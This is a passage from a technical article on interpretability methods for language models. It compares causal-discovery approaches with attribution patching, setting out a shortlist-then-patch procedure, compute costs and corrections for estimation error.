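We could instead give the method the layer order. This would fix the causal direction between the groups, which 2G-VecCI was designed to infer, and leave the task of identifying which links between them are real. CircuitLasso, the regression method of Yin and colleagues, already works this way.

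Knowing the order makes the search easier but doesn't show that the links are causal. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues compare two ways of supplying such knowledge. One sorts variables into *tiers*, where earlier tiers can affect later ones, much like layers. This method assumes that no hidden common cause affects two tiers, which is false for layers that share a prompt and a residual stream. The other uses a kind of group graph that Anand and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that Cluster-FCI also uses. It allows hidden common causes between groups, but then it may be impossible to tell from the data whether a link reflects an effect or a shared cause.

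### Shortlisting, then patching

A more practical approach is to use a fast method to choose promising groups, then patch only those. Mistakes in the shortlist can waste computing time or miss a group, but they don't lead to false causal claims.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces about 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B, and that patching each one would take a separate run. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues then patch the highest-scoring activations to remove false positives.

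The table gives the compute required in forward passes, assuming 1,000 candidate feature groups, 100 pairs of prompts, and a backward pass that takes as much compute as two forward passes.

| Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Patch all 1,000 groups | 100,200 |
| Shortlist 50 groups by gradient, then patch them | 5,400 |
| Shortlist 50 groups from recordings of 10,000 prompts, then patch them | 15,200 |

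Patching everything takes about 19 times as much compute as the gradient shortlist and between six and seven times as much as the observational one. If the recordings already exist, the two shortlists take about the same amount of compute. But gradients were much better than observational scores at finding influential features in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. 2G-VecCI would be a particularly awkward choice because there are 499,500 pairs of groups to compare, and it doesn't measure any group's effect on the output.

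A shortlist based on gradients can also miss important groups, for two common reasons that Kramár and colleagues identify. Sometimes attention is *saturated*, so a small change has almost no effect although a large one would. In other cases, a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, and a small error in estimating either one hides the total. Their method, AtP*, reduces both problems, and they check for remaining misses by patching random sets of the components left off the shortlist.

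The same check could reveal groups that can replace each other, which have no effect when patched alone. If we split the other 950 groups at random into two halves, patch each half, and repeat this ten times, any given pair of groups has a 99.9% chance of being in the same half at least once. This adds 2,000 forward passes, for a total of 7,400, while patching every group individually would take more than 13 times as many. However, changing 475 groups at once may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the pair, so we would need to follow up a large effect by patching smaller sets.

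Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors of attribution patching often have the same sign across many components. They therefore patch a small sample, take the median error and add it to the remaining estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

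Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, within a few thousand prompts, these corrections save more computation than learning them requires. They measured the effects of single components, so their corrections don't account for interactions within a group. The shortlisted groups would therefore still need patching as a whole.
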